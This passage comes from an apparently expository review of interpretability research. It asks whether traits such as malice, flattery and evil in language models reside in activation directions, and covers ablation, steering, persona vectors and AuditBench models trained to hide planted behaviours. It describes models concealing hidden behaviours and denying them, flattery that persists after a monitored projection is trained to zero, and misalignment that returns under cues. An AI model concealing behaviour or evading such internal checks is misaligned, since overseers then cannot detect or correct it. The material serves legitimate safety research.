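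Li and colleagues then ablated the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice, and its misalignment increased. Ablating that model's own direction reduced its misalignment. This is strong evidence that models don't all share a single misalignment direction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that even where the directions agree, different attention heads might write them. To trace which heads do so, the researchers put head outputs from the retrained model into the original model's computation.

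### Removing a model's own direction

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tested ablation on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on bad medical advice. They collected 800 answers under each condition.

| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 21.4% |
| The model's own, in the most effective band of layers | 9.8% |
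| The model's own, in all layers | 3.1% |
| A random direction | about 22% |

Removing the direction that came from insecure code did not remove the misalignment either, so the model's own direction matters. The effect is not just general damage from ablation, because the answers stayed about as coherent when the researchers ablated only the band.

Drake and Eberstadt call this evidence of necessity, but note that some misalignment remained. By the strict definition, the direction was not necessary in that band, because 46% of the original rate remained (9.8 / 21.4). Later layers may have written the direction back, or the trait may have used other dimensions. Ablating the direction at all layers lowered the rate to 3.1%, which fits the first explanation, but it also made the answers less coherent, so part of the fall may be like removing c.

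Another experiment by Drake and Eberstadt supports the second explanation. They split the weight changes from training into components and restored them in stages. Misalignment rose steadily as they restored more components, so no small part of the changes caused all the misalignment.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, got a more complete result by removing a subspace of several dimensions, instead of a single direction, throughout training. Nadaf found this subspace in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful training by running identical answers through the model twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were the same, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. Removing the subspace during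 training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference.

The model's coherence score rose from 85.9 to 96.3, so a loss of fluency can't explain the result. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour that the training data was meant to teach. Removing the subspace may have prevented broad malice only by stopping the model from learning that behaviour, so the subspace may not carry broad malice in particular.

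Pushing a model away from a direction during training can backfire. Drake and Eberstadt did this with a smaller Qwen model while training it on bad medical advice, and misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. Pushing along random directions did not raise it. They think training compensated by adding more of the persona. This may explain why Nadaf's result was different. Training can cancel a constant push by adding more of the direction, but adding it has no effect if the researcher keeps deleting it. The two experiments also used different models and training methods, so this explanation is uncertain.

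### Features that produce malice and features that remove it

Steering a model away from a feature may not reliably remove a trait, even if adding that feature strongly induces it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered four open models with sparse-autoencoder features. Adding one feature to a version of Gemma 3 27B trained on good advice made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful training. But in Qwen and Gemma 2, steering misaligned models away from the features that induced misalignment most strongly did not reliably reduce it.

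Strengthening other features also reduced misalignment, though these features had little to do with malice. In Gemma 2, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced the misalignment rate from 27.5% to 1.25%. In Llama, strengthening a feature for statements about being an assistant reduced it from 22.9% to 1.7%. Vetter and colleagues chose these features because harmful training had weakened them, but malice is probably not just a lack of polite uncertainty.

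Any of these interventions may seem complete only because the tests miss prompts that still trigger the trait. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three changes to training that seemed to prevent or cure emergent misalignment. The models passed the usual tests, but became broadly misaligned again when prompts contained cues that resembled the harmful training data. An ablation tested only on the standard eight questions could fail in the same way. The trait may also be less stable than these studies assume. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately, but the researchers traced most of the effect to differences in the length of the training answers. They found only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature.

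### What a double dissociation would add

If ablating a malice direction reduces malice but leaves sycophancy alone, the direction may be specific to malice. Or malice may be more fragile than sycophancy, so that mild damage to the model affects it first. Neuropsychologists face the same problem with brain injuries, so they look for a second patient with the opposite pattern, and call the pair of results a double dissociation. The opposite pattern in a model would be that ablating a sycophancy direction reduces sycophancy but leaves malice alone. A difference in fragility can't explain both results, and neither can a loss of fluency, which would affect both traits.

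What Drake and Eberstadt call a double dissociation concerns how training moves activations, not the effect of removing a direction. They compared models trained on secure and insecure code. All the models that started from the instruction-tuned version moved back towards the original base model by similar amounts, but only those given a light form of retraining on insecure code moved towards the misaligned persona. This is good evidence that becoming malicious is different from losing earlier safety training, but it doesn't show that either change depends on a particular direction.

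Vennemeyer and colleagues come closer to locating a trait, because they could steer sycophantic agreement and praise almost independently. If ablating each direction also reduced one behaviour and left the other mostly intact, that would show that the model normally produces the two behaviours through partly separate processes. Each process could still be spread over many directions and layers.

### Three meanings of "located"

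Saying that a trait is located in a direction could mean that the direction stores the trait, that the trait's causes pass through the direction, or that changing the direction controls the trait even though the direction normally plays no part in producing it. Similarly, an office's sales calls will stop if someone destroys the customer list, cuts the telephone line or sets off the fire alarm. The list stores information that the calls need and the line carries them, but the alarm has no part in making them.

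Only the weights persist from one conversation to the next, so a lasting trait can't be stored in a direction in the activations. Nadaf tried three methods of editing the weights after training to remove the misaligned disposition, and all three failed. In one case, about 97% of the structure re-formed inside the subspace that Nadaf had cleared. Showing that a model stores a trait also wouldn't be enough to define what the model values. Drake and Eberstadt could detect the misaligned persona in the base model, before it had learned to follow instructions, but steering towards it mostly made that model incoherent instead of malicious.

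The polite-uncertainty feature may only be a way to control the behavior, like the fire alarm. If a trait were defined by the features that can control it, the definition would depend on which interventions researchers had tried, and several unrelated features could qualify.

A value guides choices, so a definition has to identify an internal state through which the model's understanding of its options affects its choice. Ablation can provide evidence of such a state, but researchers have to test the whole path. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* points out that a second step can depend on the first, and a third on the second, without the third depending on the first. For example, a direction might determine whether a model praises a user's intelligence or taste, with a separate later component producing each kind of praise. Removing the direction would change which component was active,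 but the model would flatter the user either way.

Being on the path is not enough to make a state a value, because fluency is on the path too. The state must also rank the options, as the preference vector seems to do in Gemma, and it must do so wherever the model has the value. The directions in these experiments do not meet this standard. In Drake and Eberstadt's cleanest ablation, nearly half of the misaligned answers remained after the direction was removed from the band of layers. Anyone who defines malice as activity along that direction in those layers has to say that these answers no longer come from a malicious model, although the judge scored them by the same standard as before. If the answers are still evidence of malice, then malice is not the same as that activity.

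## Using a trait direction as the reference in alignment tests

Developers could use a direction as the reference in their tests without claiming that it is the trait, much as drink-driving laws use a blood-alcohol limit. But researchers would need to find a direction for every trait they care about. Each direction would have to keep its meaning as training changes the model, give readings that mean the same thing in different models, and stay accurate after developers start training models to score well on it.

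### A map of 53 traits

Zeng and colleagues have made the broadest attempt to find out which traits have a usable direction. They tested 53 traits in two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The traits describe how a model behaves as a clinician, as a primary-school teacher and as an agent carrying out tasks, along with general traits such as sarcasm. A judge scored each trait from 0 to 100, without steering and then with the trait's vector added at up to 2.5 times its extracted length. The researchers sorted the traits by the score without steering (the baseline) and the average gain at the strongest setting:

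- Natural traits have a baseline of at least 70 and gain at most 10 points.
- Steerable traits have a baseline below 70 and gain at least 10.
- Intractable traits have a baseline below 70 and gain at most 10, or yield no usable vector.

In the table, the first number in each pair is for Qwen3-8B and the second for gpt-oss-20b.

| Traits | Natural | Steerable | Intractable | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
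| Clinician (17) | 6, 6 | 10, 10 | 1, 1 | 18.4, 11.6 |
| General (19) | 3, 7 | 16, 7 | 0, 4 | 21.4, 11.3 |
| Teacher (8) | 6, 7 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 8.1, 3.7 |
| Agent (9) | 9, 9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3.8, 2.4 |

The general traits for gpt-oss-20b add up to 18 because the researchers could not extract an evil vector from that model. The labels are approximate, since moving the cutoff for the gain to 5 or 15 changed up to ten of them in each model, though almost all the agent traits stayed natural. The judge was also gpt-oss-20b, so that model scored its own answers.

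### Why steering says little about firm dispositions

Zeng and colleagues describe "ethical", one of the nine agent traits, as staying within safety, legal and moral limits even when this is less efficient. In one test question, another agent suggests leaving a known side effect out of a customer FAQ because mentioning it might reduce sales. Both models already scored highly on such questions, and adding the vectors for the agent traits barely changed the scores.

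Part of the reason is the scale, since a trait that scores 95 without steering can gain at most 5 points, however much the model relies on the direction. Subtracting the vector would be more informative, because a large fall in the score would suggest that the model's ethical answers depend on the direction. Zeng and colleagues did not do this systematically, so we can't tell from their results whether the ethical direction helps cause these models' ethical answers.

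Steering upwards is most informative about traits that a model could show but usually doesn't. It is least informative about the model's strongest dispositions, which are often the ones developers most want to confirm. It is also less informative about traits that a model strongly resists. Feng and colleagues found that traits in conflict with safety training were hard to induce even with strong steering.

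Adding the vector lowered the score for some natural traits. In gpt-oss-20b, the average score dropped by 27.4 points for humour, 15.4 for calmness when a patient is distressed, and 8.4 for empathy. Strong steering probably made the answers worse in general. But it also raised the projection onto the empathy vector, so defining empathy by projection would imply that the model had become more empathetic.

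Zeng and colleagues also predicted the labels from the unsteered scores alone, without computing any vector. They got 49 of 53 right for Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 for gpt-oss-20b. Some agreement was inevitable because they define the labels partly by these scores. Even so, most of the map's information about a trait comes from the model's unsteered answers.

### A direction borrowed from another model

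The usual procedure failed for evil in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write evil answers, which left nothing to average. Zeng and colleagues instead used a public version of the model that someone else had retrained to put completing a task above honesty and consent. This version gave evil answers when told to, with an average score of 55.6, compared with 3.8 under the opposite instruction. Adding the resulting vector to the original model raised its evil score to as much as 61.6.

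Most of the scores behind that average must have been near one end of the scale or the other, because their standard deviation was 44.4, close to the maximum of √(61.6 × 38.4), or 48.6, for scores between 0 and 100 with that average. When the steered model did refuse, it often did so partway through its written reasoning, after identifying that it was heading towards something harmful.

A definition based on directions does not clearly settle how evil the original model is. If a model needs its own evil vector to have a level of evil, the original has no such level. But the vector was missing because the model refused to act out evil, so the definition would depend on the model's behaviour. If the vector borrowed from a retrained version counts, the original's level of evil depends on answers written by a different model, and another retrained version might supply a different vector. Zeng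 and colleagues don't claim to have found a unique direction for harmfulness, and they did not check whether a random vector of the same length would have had a similar effect.

The most reasonable conclusion is that the original model can produce evil text when someone interferes with its activations, but isn't disposed to. Its refusals under steering support this. Steering had made the projection high, so something other than that projection led the model to refuse.

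### Whether a direction survives training

Developers would want to use the same trait direction as the reference before and after training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* followed four traits through the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The study extracted vectors at up to 17 points and found working ones within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Some may have existed earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherently. Vectors from these early stages could still steer the finished assistant.

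However, the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, an angle of about 73 degrees. That similarity is far higher than chance would produce in a space with thousands of dimensions, and adding an early vector still moves the activation somewhat along the final direction, which may be enough to steer the model. But the two vectors can give opposite readings of the same activation, as could the vectors in earlier examples that steered the model similarly.

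The model's evil answers used to compute the vectors also became more sadistic during early pretraining, so later vectors may represent a somewhat different kind of evil.

A direction's effect on behaviour would change during training even if the direction itself stayed fixed. Evil and sycophancy vectors had less effect on OLMo-3 after the stage that trains it to prefer some answers to others, so a threshold chosen before that stage would be wrong afterwards. In Apertus 8B, evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining hardly affected the finished assistant.

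Smaller amounts of training are less of a problem. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chen and colleagues' persona vectors could predict and control the personality changes caused by narrow retraining. They explain that such retraining can work much like steering, by adding a constant vector to the residual stream. But a trait direction cannot detect a change in personality if the added vector is at right angles to it, because the projection onto that direction stays the same. This may be why the assistant's preference probe missed the preferences of the Qwen model that Gilg and colleagues trained to be a sadist.

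*Personality Vector* (2025) compared a model retrained to have a personality with one that was only told to have it, and found cosine similarities above 0.90 between their activations. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because much of the similarity can come from what the activations share with any answer to the same question. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although they differ from (10, 0) in opposite directions. Comparing how each model's activations changed from the original model's would be more informative.

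Projections can also change for reasons unrelated to the trait. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tried to instil 24 traits using prompts, examples and two kinds of training. Across many runs, the models' behaviour changed in characteristic ways whichever trait they targeted. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, drifted back towards how it behaved before it was trained as an assistant. If a sycophancy reading rises after retraining, researchers should therefore check whether it also rises after retraining on something unrelated.

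### Steadier personality scores

Comparing models raises a further difficulty, because each has its own activation space and its own vector. Steering worked best at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and at layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b, and a projection of 3 in one model means nothing in the other. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* proposes a way to put projections on a common scale. It takes the average activation when the model answers without being told to show or avoid a trait, and finds how far this lies along the line between the two prompted extremes:

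c = (v_n · v) / (v · v)

score = s₋ + c(s₊ − s₋)

Here v is the persona vector, v_n is the neutral average minus the average without the trait, and s₊ and s₋ are a judge's average scores for answers with and without the trait. In the two-dimensional example, the averages were (4, 1) with the trait and (1, 2) without it. If neutral answers average (2, 2), then v_n is (1, 0) and c is 3/10. If s₊ is 90 and s₋ is 10, the model scores 10 + 0.3 × 80 = 34. If a more cautious judge gave 70 and 30 instead, the model would score 42 with the same activations.

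The researchers measured the Big Five personality traits with ten versions of each method's prompts. The table gives two of their results, with the standard deviation across versions.

| Method | Extraversion, Qwen 2.5 7B | Neuroticism, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 50-item questionnaire | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 42.5 ± 10.4 |
| 120-item questionnaire | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 30.6 ± 8.9 |
| Judge's score for open answers | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 12.1 ± 3.1 |
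| Projection | 42.9 ± 2.5 | 32.1 ± 1.1 |

Projections varied least for every trait, although for agreeableness in Qwen they barely improved on the judge (0.68 compared with 0.69). This is an advantage over questionnaires, whose results can depend heavily on wording. But a steady measure can still be consistently wrong. The methods' scores for Llama's neuroticism differ by up to 30 points, and low variation doesn't show which is right. The paper claims lower variance, not correct absolute scores.

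Some of the variation may also be real. If a model is outgoing when asked about parties and reserved when asked about work, its scores should depend on the questions. A method that gives nearly the same score every time could miss that difference.

The choice of scale also matters in the study of chatbot designers. Karny and colleagues call their projections "ground truth persona scores". They set the top of each scale using the most extreme reading from prompts written to express the trait as strongly as possible, then compared the scores with people's guesses on the same range. If the strongest empathy prompt had produced a reading twice as high, every chatbot's empathy score would have halved, and people would have seemed to overestimate empathy even more. How wrong people were about the level of a trait therefore depends partly on how the researchers set the scale. People's guesses correlated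 with the readings on all fifteen traits, at 0.68 for empathy, so they could often tell which prompts would produce higher readings. Seeing the scores increased people's trust in their chatbots from 5.1 to 5.6 out of 7, but didn't make them more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

### Models with a planted trait

Researchers can test a possible reference on a model whose trait they planted themselves. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations, and the rest from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a fictional model, PRISM-4, had shown it. The researchers then trained all 56 models not to admit the behaviour.

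An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A judge compared the guesses with the behaviour the researchers had trained into it. The correct answers therefore came from the training recipe, and readings of the models' internals were among the methods being tested. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals, by having a second model write varied passages for the target to continue.

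Internal tools helped less. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. Steering towards honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%. None of these tools was a persona vector for the planted trait. Making one starts with a description of the trait, so an investigator would have had to guess the trait first. A direction is therefore better suited to checking for a suspected trait than to finding an unsuspected one.

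*Activation Oracles* (2025) had more success with a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The question-answering model did better than earlier internal methods on three tests with models that kept secrets, and it matched or beat the best prompting methods on two of the three. It also identified a model that had been retrained on risky financial advice, even though the prompt was harmless.

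However, a test can recover what researchers planted without detecting the trait itself. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models that learned false facts from invented documents. When asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, the models often revealed the planted fact because of quirks in those documents. An internal reading might similarly pick up traces of the training material that a naturally acquired trait wouldn't leave.

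### Recipe, behaviour and direction

The training recipe is also an imperfect reference, because training sometimes fails. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compared 13 AuditBench models with an ordinary Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the researchers had to be confident that it did so at least 20 percentage points more often than the ordinary model. Seven passed. The other six may still have changed somewhat, but a detector that found nothing in them might have been right, even though it would be scored as wrong against the recipe.

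Hunter and colleagues had a similar problem in 24 of their 240 runs, where the model's score on the intended trait hardly moved in the right direction. Even successful training often changed other traits too. Training models on examples of cooperation raised their willingness to comply with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations, and training on virtue ethics raised their spitefulness by 0.56. The side effects also depended on the method, since those of training on examples had a correlation of only 0.42 with those of training with rewards. Calling a model "cooperative" because it was trained on cooperation would therefore miss much of what it had learned.

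Held-out behaviour, which is how a model behaves in situations that researchers kept out of its training, can reveal both failures and side effects. But the tests may miss the situations that matter, such as a trigger nobody tried or a time when the model believes it is unobserved.

A direction is most useful when a model's behaviour doesn't match what it was trained on. Suppose researchers train a model on documents saying that it always defers to users. In tests it defers 10% of the time, compared with 8% before, but its projection onto a deference vector has doubled. The model might defer under some condition that the tests missed. Or it might represent the documents' description of it as deferential without acting on it. The projection gives the researchers a good reason to keep testing, for instance with users who claim authority or get angry. If they find a condition under which the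 model defers, the direction will have helped them find a gap in their tests. If they find none after thousands of varied tests, they should doubt that the higher projection means the model is more deferential.

In most such cases, broad tests of held-out behaviour are the best of the three references, because developers want to know what the model will do. The recipe is better for checking whether a training method worked as intended.

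### Training on the reading

Training a model to have a low projection on a direction that predicts malice can stop the projection from predicting malice. The same problem can arise with flattery. Suppose a model flatters users whenever the sum of two activations, a and b, is at least 2, and at first a = 2 and b = 0. Subtracting the activations for answers where both are 0 from those for flattering answers gives the vector (2, 0), so the projection measures only a. If a developer penalises this projection while users' ratings still reward flattery, training can shift the activations to a = 0 and b = 2, which reduces the projection to zero but leaves the model flattering users as much as before.

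Training might also remove the flattery, which would lower the projection too, but the developer can no longer use the projection to tell whether the model still flatters. Training a model to have a high projection has the same drawback. A model rewarded for activity along an honesty direction might learn to represent honesty more strongly while it writes, without telling the truth more often.

Confessions were a useful sign of hidden behaviour in Sheshadri and colleagues' models until the researchers trained against them. Before that training, many of the models readily admitted their hidden behaviour when asked. Afterwards they confessed much less often, but all of them still showed the behaviour more than the original Llama did. Trait directions may be no more reliable when used in training. When Drake and Eberstadt tried to push a model away from a misaligned persona during training,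 its misalignment doubled.

A trait direction can lose some of its independence as a test even if it is never used in training. Suppose a developer makes 100 versions of a model that are all equally malicious, and releases the one with the lowest malice reading. If the readings contain random, normally distributed errors, the lowest will be about 2.5 standard deviations below the true level on average. That reading is low because of measurement error, so it doesn't prove that the released version is safe. Measuring that version again would correct for random error, but would not detect malice that the model represents in a way the direction misses.

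Developers can reduce these problems by keeping some readings out of both training and selection. They can also extract the vector again after training. In the flattery example, a new comparison of answers would give (0, 2). This vector would detect the flattery again, but it is at right angles to the original. Researchers would know to use the new vector only because the model was still flattering people.
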